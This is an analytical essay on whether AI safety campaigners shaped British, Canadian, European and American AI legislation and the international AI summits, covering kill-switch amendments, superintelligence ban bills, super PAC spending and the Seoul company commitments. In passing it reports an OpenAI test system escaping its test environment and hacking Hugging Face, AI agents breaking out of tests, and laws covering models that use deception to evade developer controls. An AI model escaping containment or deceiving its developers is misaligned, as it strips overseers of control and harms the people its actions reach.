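Ministers control most of the Commons timetable and usually the outcome of its votes, so access to them matters more than access to backbenchers. Using official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, which leads on AI policy, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

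The contrast between 530 and one exaggerates the gap, because it compares more than 50 organisations with a single group that had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. Many of the industry's meetings may have been about investment or public contracts rather than safety rules. The disclosures also omit meetings with ministers' advisers, so they may undercount both sides' contact with government. ControlAI, for example, says it has briefed the prime minister's office. Even so, the 8.7 to 1 ratio, which compares industry with everyone else, suggests that ministers hear the case for binding rules far less often than they hear from the companies those rules would cover.

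### From signatures to debates

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which speakers raised the threat from superintelligence. ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), wrote that the group's work "led to" both. lgonza and a co-author wrote that ControlAI had "spearheaded" them. García Martínez, who did much of the briefing, said only that the threat came up in both debates and that one was specifically about an international moratorium.

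García Martínez gave two other reasons for Parliament's growing interest: tools for making sexualised deepfakes had led some members to doubt that existing law was adequate, and AI was visibly improving. Both could explain a general debate about AI, but they don't explain a debate on a moratorium as well, because few peers would have thought of that proposal unprompted. About 50 of ControlAI's 140 first briefings were with members of the Lords, so the group probably influenced the moratorium debate.

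MPs had debated AI safety the previous month in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs where debates can't change the law. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. The group told potential donors that this had put it in a strong position to work with those MPs on amendments.

Trazzi asked publicly how the group knew that, and how many MPs had used its notes. Miller replied that he believed three had: Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam. Mohamed had since tabled one of the group's amendments and asked for its advice on questions to ministers. Lake had not tabled the amendment but was still replying to messages. In the same exchange, Miller disclosed that the film screening had drawn a small audience.

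More campaign claims should be checked this way. Anyone with the notes can compare them with three speeches in Hansard, Parliament's official record, whereas a claim like "a strong position" is impossible to check. Matching passages would be almost conclusive evidence that PauseAI UK supplied the words. They wouldn't show that the MPs would otherwise have stayed silent, and several speakers had already been interested enough to sign the group's open letter to Google DeepMind that summer.

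### What happened to the kill switch

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled the most ambitious amendment to come out of this work. ControlAI advised on the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), which would have added emergency shutdown powers to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates security rules for essential services. The full text of the amendment appears in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

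NC12 would have let a minister order a data centre or an AI system to shut down if there were reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security breach that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for such an order, and the minister would have had to explain any order to Parliament within seven days. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* pointed out that this could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

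Parliament's page for *Alex Sobel's amendment* lists eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, and Mohamed, an independent. Lake and Mohamed also worked with PauseAI UK, so two groups could each count the same two MPs as successes.

The parliamentary session ended in April before MPs reached the amendment, but the government carried the bill over to the next session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Sobel argued for the power again on 2 June, telling the Commons that Britain could not "pull the plug" on a dangerous AI cyberattack, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). NC12 came up for debate on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records three votes on amendments that day, none of them on NC12. The Commons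 then passed the bill.

NC12 would almost certainly have lost a vote. The three amendments that MPs voted on had between 77 and 162 supporters, and the government defeated each by at least 84 votes.

MPs did not vote on Mohamed's amendment either. It was probably amendment 6, which closely matches PauseAI UK's proposal. Amendment 6 would have required the national team that handles cyber incidents to send the AI Security Institute technical information within 72 hours about any incident that materially involved machine learning.

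Sobel then urged the House of Lords, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, to take up the kill switch, and Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron did so. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extended the original to cover AI providers whose systems ran outside British data centres, and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to comply. ControlAI names Clement-Jones among its supporters, but he chaired a Lords committee on AI years before the group existed, so he may well have wanted such a power anyway.

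In September the government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quoted the BBC. This is a fair objection to using a kill switch against superintelligence, which could be built in another country, but a weaker one for the other emergency NC12 covered, an attack run from computers in a British data centre.

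### The government's own clause

Just over a month later, the government proposed AI powers of its own in the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported an amendment tabled on 19 October to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, what is probably the same amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Secondary legislation would set out the details later.

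If this becomes law, it will be the most substantial change in British AI law since the activists began lobbying, so it matters whether they influenced it. British governments often resist a backbench amendment and later introduce a milder version as their own. Like amendment 6, the October clause was meant to help the state learn from AI incidents. It also resembles another of Kidron's amendments, which would have required the AI Security Institute to assess certain AI products before release.

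However, the government would probably have wanted powers to investigate AI incidents even if nobody had tabled NC12. In July, an AI system that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and hacked the startup Hugging Face, and more hacking stories followed. Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose AI minister attends cabinet. The clause also leaves out shutdown powers, which ControlAI wanted most. The activists may have helped by putting amendments to ministers while the bill could still be changed, but nothing public shows that they changed the decision. Departmental emails might, and they are recent enough that officials should still have them.

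### A ban on superintelligence and the missing AI bill

On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI has been inviting parliamentarians to table a bill it drafted for the same purpose. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

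This letter is better evidence of a change in what politicians will support than the 125 signatures are, because it calls for a ban. It suggests that ControlAI's gradual approach can work, since staff began with a mild statement and then found dozens of people willing to endorse a much stronger one. The letter also came after the summer's hacking incidents, which would have made a ban easier to support.

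The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills very rarely pass without government help. The second reading was set for 13 November. Sobel wrote beforehand that the bill might not deliver an international agreement, but would make the government confront the problem.

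The binding regulation that ControlAI's signatories originally asked for has not arrived either. Labour promised it in its 2024 manifesto, before most of the lobbying began, but more than two years of lobbying have not got the government to keep that promise. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for an AI bill and a single regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Sobel chairs that committee, so this pressure was not entirely independent. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found ministers still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

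### Hearings in Canada

ControlAI has used the same approach in Canada with one staff member, who met about 100 legislators in nine months. Miotti says this work led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti and a colleague testified, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

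The witness list is decent evidence that ControlAI affected who spoke, because legislators don't usually invite two people from a small British campaign group without some prior contact. It is weaker evidence that ControlAI caused the hearings, because a committee that had already decided to study AI would also have needed witnesses. The claim that ControlAI caused them would be much stronger if it briefed committee members before the committee agreed to the study, and one of those members proposed it.

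Hearings are also an early stage of policymaking. They put warnings on the public record and let legislators question experts, but they don't oblige the government to do anything. Neither Miotti nor lgonza reports a Canadian law or government commitment that followed from them. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence, which will test the support it has built more than the hearings did.

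### The European Parliament

In the EU, PauseAI has relied on volunteers. In February 2026 it trained organisers in Brussels for two days and then held a public conference in the European Parliament. Eight members of the Parliament attended, about 1% of the total. Some of the volunteers followed up by meeting their own representatives.

The most useful contact was Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped steer the EU's AI Act through it. At the conference he argued that the Act is more than a product safety law, and that its code of practice could be extended to cover AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them. That would matter because many of the risks that worry PauseAI could arise before release. PauseAI UK hopes to work with him on it. But Benifei had been legislating on AI for years, and his speech doesn't show that the activists changed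 his mind.

One member of the European Parliament agreed with the activists but asked for more public support. PauseAI could see this as confirming its strategy of building a public mandate, but the member may also have been politely avoiding a commitment. The request would mean more if the member had said how much support would be enough, or what they would do once they had it.

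## Have activists changed American law?

California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and in 2025 the US Senate rejected a plan to block such state laws. Legislators, state officials and professional advocacy groups did most of the documented work behind these decisions. Neither state law limits how powerful a model a company may build. By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing much bolder measures, including a ban on superintelligence, but none had become law by 4 December.

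### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and be legally liable for catastrophic harm. Three professional advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped draft and promote it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former lab employees also urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than the risk of their uses.

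Encode is hard to classify. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager and it grew as a network of student volunteers, but by the time of these bills it had paid staff who negotiated with legislators. Its history is decent evidence that volunteers can build an organisation that influences a bill, but it doesn't show that marches or letters from the public persuaded a governor.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their 2025 report favoured making companies disclose more about their safety work. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on the report for a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again among the sponsors, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

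Other states made the same retreat. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in California, New York and Michigan wrote bills that focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The two laws are modest, but FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both cover incidents in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which a later federal draft left out.

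SB 1047's sponsors can therefore claim some influence on two laws, even though their own bill failed. The case for crediting volunteers is weaker, because a veto, an expert report and a narrower bill explain the outcome in California fairly well without them. The volunteers' support may still have helped the sponsors keep votes.

Newsom has since become keener on regulation. On 18 September 2026 he ordered California to speed up work on a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). He gave the order ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while several possible presidential candidates were hurrying to publish plans for AI.

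### The Senate vote on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the ban in June so that states would have to accept it to get certain federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

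Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions and parents' groups publicly opposed the ban. The crucial senator was probably Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She agreed on a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate, then abandoned the deal because she thought it would leave technology companies free to exploit children and artists. Parents' groups and Nashville's musicians had been making those arguments, which have little to do with superintelligence.

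The result was less certain than the lopsided vote makes it look. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the deal had collapsed, so the question is why a few Republicans turned against it in the last days. Any calls that AI safety volunteers made to senators that month would have been a small part of the pressure, but even a small contribution could have been valuable because the ban would have discouraged California and New York from enacting their laws later that year.

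### Contact with Congress

ControlAI began using its British method in Washington in mid-2025. According to Andrea, it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, and ControlAI has since said it has briefed over 100 members and staff. These totals don't separate politicians from aides, whereas nine in ten of its first briefings in Britain were with politicians. Aides draft bills and advise on votes, but briefing them is a weaker sign of political interest. About half of those briefed in Britain went on to support the campaign, but Andrea gives no equivalent figure for Congress.

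Ordinary supporters have played a much larger part in the American campaign than in the British one. By January 2026 some 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages to legislators in the two countries. British supporters sent a little over 10,000 emails, so American legislators must have received roughly 150,000 messages. If all of these went to Congress, its 535 members received an average of about 280 each, or fewer than ten a week since mid-2025. That is enough for a small office to notice, but it is not a large volume. The total for both countries has since passed 195,000.

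PauseAI US also organises letters to members of Congress and meets with their offices. These meetings are closer to grassroots activism in the strict sense when volunteers attend, because volunteers are also constituents and paid lobbyists usually aren't.

Irreplaceable also hoped the October 2026 walkout would spur federal legislation, KQED reported. The House was in recess that day, so members were more likely to be campaigning in their districts. That may have suited a scattered protest better than a week in session.

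### What the federal proposals would do

By early December members of Congress had put forward five main proposals.

| Proposal | Who and when (2026) | What it would do | How close it comes to activists' demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), 23 July | Make developers build in a shutdown that a human can trigger | Resembles the emergency power that ControlAI backed in Britain, but is not a pause |
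| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), 23 July; later revised by Trahan | Set up a regulator and independent evaluations, with power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards | Distant, unless the regulator often used its power to block |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat), early December | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Partial: a licence to release is not a licence to build |
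| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican), early December | Put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow | Could become a slowdown, but most of it would start after 18 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat), announced 3 September | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new agency has set rules | Very close to ControlAI's and Irreplaceable's demands |

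The Sanders bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, and individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would let an American agency end the pause by writing rules, while PauseAI wants an international agency in that role and StopAI would object to the pause ending at all. The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

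Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three measures that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Its most unusual clause would let officials cap the growth of a model's capabilities, or of the resources used to develop it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would, in effect, allow a ban on fully automated AI research. For a group that wants a pause, this clause in a bill with a Republican backer may be worth more than a complete ban with no chance of passing. But a future official would have to choose to use it, and AI could advance a long way in 18 months.

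All five proposals will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control Congress, and many said in September that they would take up AI regulation in 2027.

The executive branch has moved faster. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, writing the Trump administration's current practice on model releases into law. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This is a large change for an administration that spent much of the previous year fighting state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials had dismissed such risks for months, and the security scare is a simpler explanation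 for their change of position than activism.

### What prompted the bills

Neither Lieu nor Sanders cited protests as a reason for his bill. Lieu cited the Hugging Face hack. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes alarming messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another and lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their systems became too dangerous. It doesn't mention campaign groups or constituents' letters. The sponsors may have credited activists elsewhere, and a press release is weak evidence of who helped write a bill.

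OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. Congressional offices rarely write a bill from scratch in two days, so Lieu's office may already have had the idea and introduced the bill when it did because of the incident. The idea could have come from ControlAI, which had been promoting a kill switch in Britain since March and briefing Congress throughout that time. It could also have come from SB 1047, which had contained a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

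Activists more plausibly influenced Sanders. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His announcement came five days before Coxon's resignation and nearly seven weeks before the walkout, so neither can have caused it. But ControlAI supporters had been asking legislators for this kind of ban for months before his announcement.

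Sanders had also changed what he was asking for. In March he and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented as a pause to keep humanity safe. ControlAI opposes relying on such moratoriums because they wouldn't stop superintelligence from being built elsewhere. The September bill focused on superintelligence itself and added the search for international agreements, so it was much closer to ControlAI's position. Campaigners could have caused that change, but AI agents breaking out of their tests that summer could have prompted it without them. Notes from the people who drafted the bill might show what caused the change. Registered lobbyists' quarterly reports, which name the bills they worked on, would at least show who had been in touch.

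The role of lab employees is better documented. Several endorsed the Sanders bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes dozens of members calling for urgent action that September, prompted by Coxon's warning. According to the privacy association IAPP, OpenAI also reportedly contacted congressional offices on 9 September and urged members to act.

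The extinction argument doesn't persuade everyone. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This member still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject. ControlAI doesn't soften its message about extinction when it briefs legislators, and some legislators presumably react the same way.

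PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) linked a group of Democratic bills in June to pressure from people concerned about what AI was doing to their communities. That pressure was mostly not for a pause in AI development.

### How the FRONTIER Act lost its override of state laws

Successive drafts of the FRONTIER Act are a clearer case of critics getting something they wanted. Obernolte and Trahan's first version, published in June as the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The think tank FAI explained that the narrower July bill would override only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. By December, Trahan's revised bill left stronger state laws in place, as did the MONITOR and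 SAFE AI Acts. Hashim and colleagues call that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

FAI says the June draft drew heavy criticism for overriding state law, so critics may have forced the change. The best-documented critics were professionals, such as Bullock, who called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its treatment of state law made it harmful overall. Professional groups also endorsed the July version, including Fathom, which wants a market of independent organisations to check AI systems. The bill relies on such organisations.

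Party politics may explain the last step better than criticism does. Obernolte, a Republican, had not formally signed on to the December version, and Trahan's party was about to take control of Congress, so she had less need to offer the industry a single national rulebook in return for Republican votes.

Some of the industry's safety-minded lobbying also pushed for weaker rules. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent. Many safety advocates also criticised the bill.

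### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit in February. A spokesman said the gift could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

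By late June, the safety side's committees had outspent the industry side's, nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Transformer figures reported by Fortune (2026). Very little of the safety side's spending was grassroots money. Public First spent about $15 million on one House primary in New York, 25 times what PauseAI says it has spent since 2023.

The two networks fought hardest over that primary. Public First supported Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. The result provides almost no evidence of how voters view AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

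Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race in November, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. White counted the two industries together, and Democrats won both chambers that year, so the count can't show that AI money put voters off.

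The spending could have influenced other candidates even if it changed no election results. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) in June that one of the main purposes of the spending was to warn other candidates about taking a position on AI. Bores's defeat may have frightened some of them, but the November elections made the threat look weaker. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia had already won a state Senate race after refusing a White House request to drop his AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned against the industry's money. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

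Wang (2026) gives a more suspicious account in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, arguing that a network of wealthy donors and nonprofits used the summer's events to build support for a slowdown. Many AI safety groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. Wang documents real funding links, including some of Encode's. But shared donors and old jobs are weak evidence of a joint plan, and the Hugging Face incident comes before the campaign in Wang's own timeline. Wang also notes that Lieu and Obernolte have both accepted donations from Anthropic. American companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so that money must have come from employees or a political committee. If Wang were right about the network, the credit for the bills would go to well-funded professionals, and volunteers would deserve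 even less of it.

### AI as a voting issue

In a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

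The same voters were much more decisive about data centres. In 41 local ballot contests on 3 November, the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The result is overwhelming, though it probably overstates national hostility to data centres, because opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win.

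Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had also helped Democrats win important races. This is compatible with the 1% figure, because someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might well tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote.

These results offer only limited encouragement to activists who fear extinction. People objected to data centres because of water, power bills, surveillance and the small number of jobs they provide. Politicians can also restrict where companies build data centres without restricting the AI they develop. In September, while dozens of members were calling for action on Coxon's warning, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, scheduled a vote on a narrow data-centre bill and gave no sign of planning anything broader.

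## Have protests influenced the international AI summits?

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and activists have campaigned before each one. There is no public evidence that activists changed a summit's agenda or final text. Governments at the first summit warned of catastrophic risk, as activists wanted, but Britain's prime minister was already pressing for that wording. Activists have gained more from the promises companies made at the Seoul summit, because they can now quote those promises back to the companies.

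### What a summit can decide

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted the others. The series has no permanent organiser, so each host has wide freedom to choose the theme and the guests. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* calls the series improvised and in need of a more formal structure.

Governments usually end a summit with a legally non-binding joint declaration, and companies sometimes add voluntary pledges. PauseAI wants governments to use a summit to start negotiating a treaty. Its *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* cites as a precedent the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

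### Did a protest bring about the first summit?

PauseAI's boldest suggestion is that it helped start the summit series. It says that its primary goal was to convince one government to hold a summit, and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". It doesn't explicitly say that the protest caused the announcement, but readers could easily infer this.

Britain announced the summit on 7 June 2023. The earliest protests on PauseAI's own list took place outside Google DeepMind on 19 May and outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May. Both were less than three weeks before the announcement, so either the five-week figure is wrong or the list leaves out an earlier protest. Activists at both protests demanded a summit to pause AI development. The claim that protests influenced the summit therefore passes a hoop test, a check that is necessary but not sufficient,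 because the demand came first and the government then announced a summit, though not a pause.

But the government had other reasons to act. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited a warning from leading experts the previous week, discussions among G7 leaders in Hiroshima, and a meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The meeting, on 24 May, covered existential threats and ways for countries to work together on safety, according to the government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The summit announcement also promoted Britain as a place for AI companies to invest, and it didn't mention protests.

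Officials might have left protesters out even if they had noticed them, but there was little to notice. The two people at PauseAI's first British protest set up a table and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. PauseAI had also called a rally in Parliament Square for 8 June to demand a summit, but Sunak announced one on 7 June. The rally's organisers were probably not in touch with the summit's planners. The experts and company heads are a much more likely cause of the summit than the protesters.

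### Bletchley Park

Before the summit, PauseAI (2023) called for an immediate and indefinite pause on frontier AI research and development. It wanted regulations and hardware restrictions to apply before companies started training a model, and asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already said that a pause "would be premature" and that he didn't expect the summit to produce "hard controls".

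PauseAI and its collaborators planned protests for 21 October at seven locations in six countries, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever* (2023). PauseAI held another protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a small group, bought billboards in London asking for a pause and reported that ControlAI was running a bigger campaign there. ControlAI also publicised a YouGov poll in which 60% of the British public supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

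In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It was striking that China and the United States both agreed to this. But *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October, two days before the international protests, that Sunak was already asking other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm".

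PauseAI had held smaller protests in London that summer, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence. But PauseAI and Britain, the summit's host, already agreed about much of the danger. PauseAI's call to protest credited Britain with acknowledging virtually every risk from AI. They disagreed about whether to stop development, and the declaration reflected Britain's position. The governments promised to cooperate on research, testing and policy, but set no limit on what companies could build.

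The idea of a pause did reach the discussions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, including one on losing control of AI that Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired. It suggests that governments might consider greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause". No other summit document here comes as close to the activists' main demand. The summary doesn't show who raised the idea, and Britain published the document as a record of the discussion, not as government policy. Protesters may have made the idea more familiar, but many well-known figures had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause, so researchers at the summit would have known about the idea without any protest.

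Two days before the summit, other activists held a rival "People's Summit" to complain that the government was neglecting the harm AI was already doing, according to The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023). The Institute for Government (2023) noted similar criticism of the summit's "doom-laden focus". Sunak kept that focus despite the criticism, which suggests that he was following his own priorities more than the loudest campaigners.

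### Seoul and the companies' promises

On 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit, PauseAI supporters protested in thirteen countries. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted about 20 people outside the British science and technology department. The protesters wanted governments to freeze development of new frontier models and let it continue only if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. PauseAI (2024) also asked policymakers to stop companies from building superintelligence.

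PauseAI had also suggested that delegates spend a few days of the summit learning about AI and the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, and then negotiate a treaty. If the hosts had adopted those lessons, it would be good evidence of PauseAI's influence, because few others would have proposed them. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, they instead held a two-day "mini summit", partly online, on safety, innovation and inclusivity. In a ministerial statement, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 2024), but they did not agree to pause anything.

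The more important result was that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined in February 2025, including Nvidia and two Chinese companies (MLex, 2025). The full text is in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The main commitments are more specific than anything governments had agreed to, but each leaves companies some discretion.

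| What each company promised | How much room it has |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit | Its approach may change later if it explains why in public |
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | It sets the thresholds itself, with outside input |
| Not develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risks below those thresholds | It judges for itself whether the risks are low enough |
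| Be open with the public about how it carries out its promises | It may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details |
| Explain how outsiders, including civil society and the public, take part in assessing risks | It can answer that they take no part |

The third promise resembles a pause but is much narrower than the one PauseAI wants, because it applies to one company's model while other companies can continue. It also differs from a conditional pause, because a company that finds its model too dangerous is supposed to stop even if its competitors don't.

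The protesters' demand for safety evaluations partly matches the commitments, but the idea predates the May protests. Six months earlier, participants in a Bletchley roundtable had discussed risk thresholds and company policies for deciding when it was safe to build more capable models, and they wanted better policies within months. A minister told UK Parliament that Britain had encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. OpenAI had adopted its own framework in 2023. The UK government said in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the commitments built on the Bletchley agreements, earlier American pledges and a G7 code of conduct.

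Officials are also very unlikely to have drafted the text and got sixteen companies to approve it in the eight days after the protests. The government's announcement quotes executives, academics and several nonprofits but no protest group, which is weak evidence against influence because governments like to quote prestigious supporters. On balance, company policies, officials and safety researchers explain the commitments well enough without the protests.

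### How activists use the commitments

The commitments have been useful to activists, whoever deserves credit for them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted at the time that they would help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety pledges, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

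Activists can win an argument about a broken promise more easily than one about extinction, because politicians can believe that a company should keep its word without believing that superintelligence is close or that anyone should pause. Activists also don't have to design a safety standard and persuade people that it is reasonable, because the company has already accepted one.

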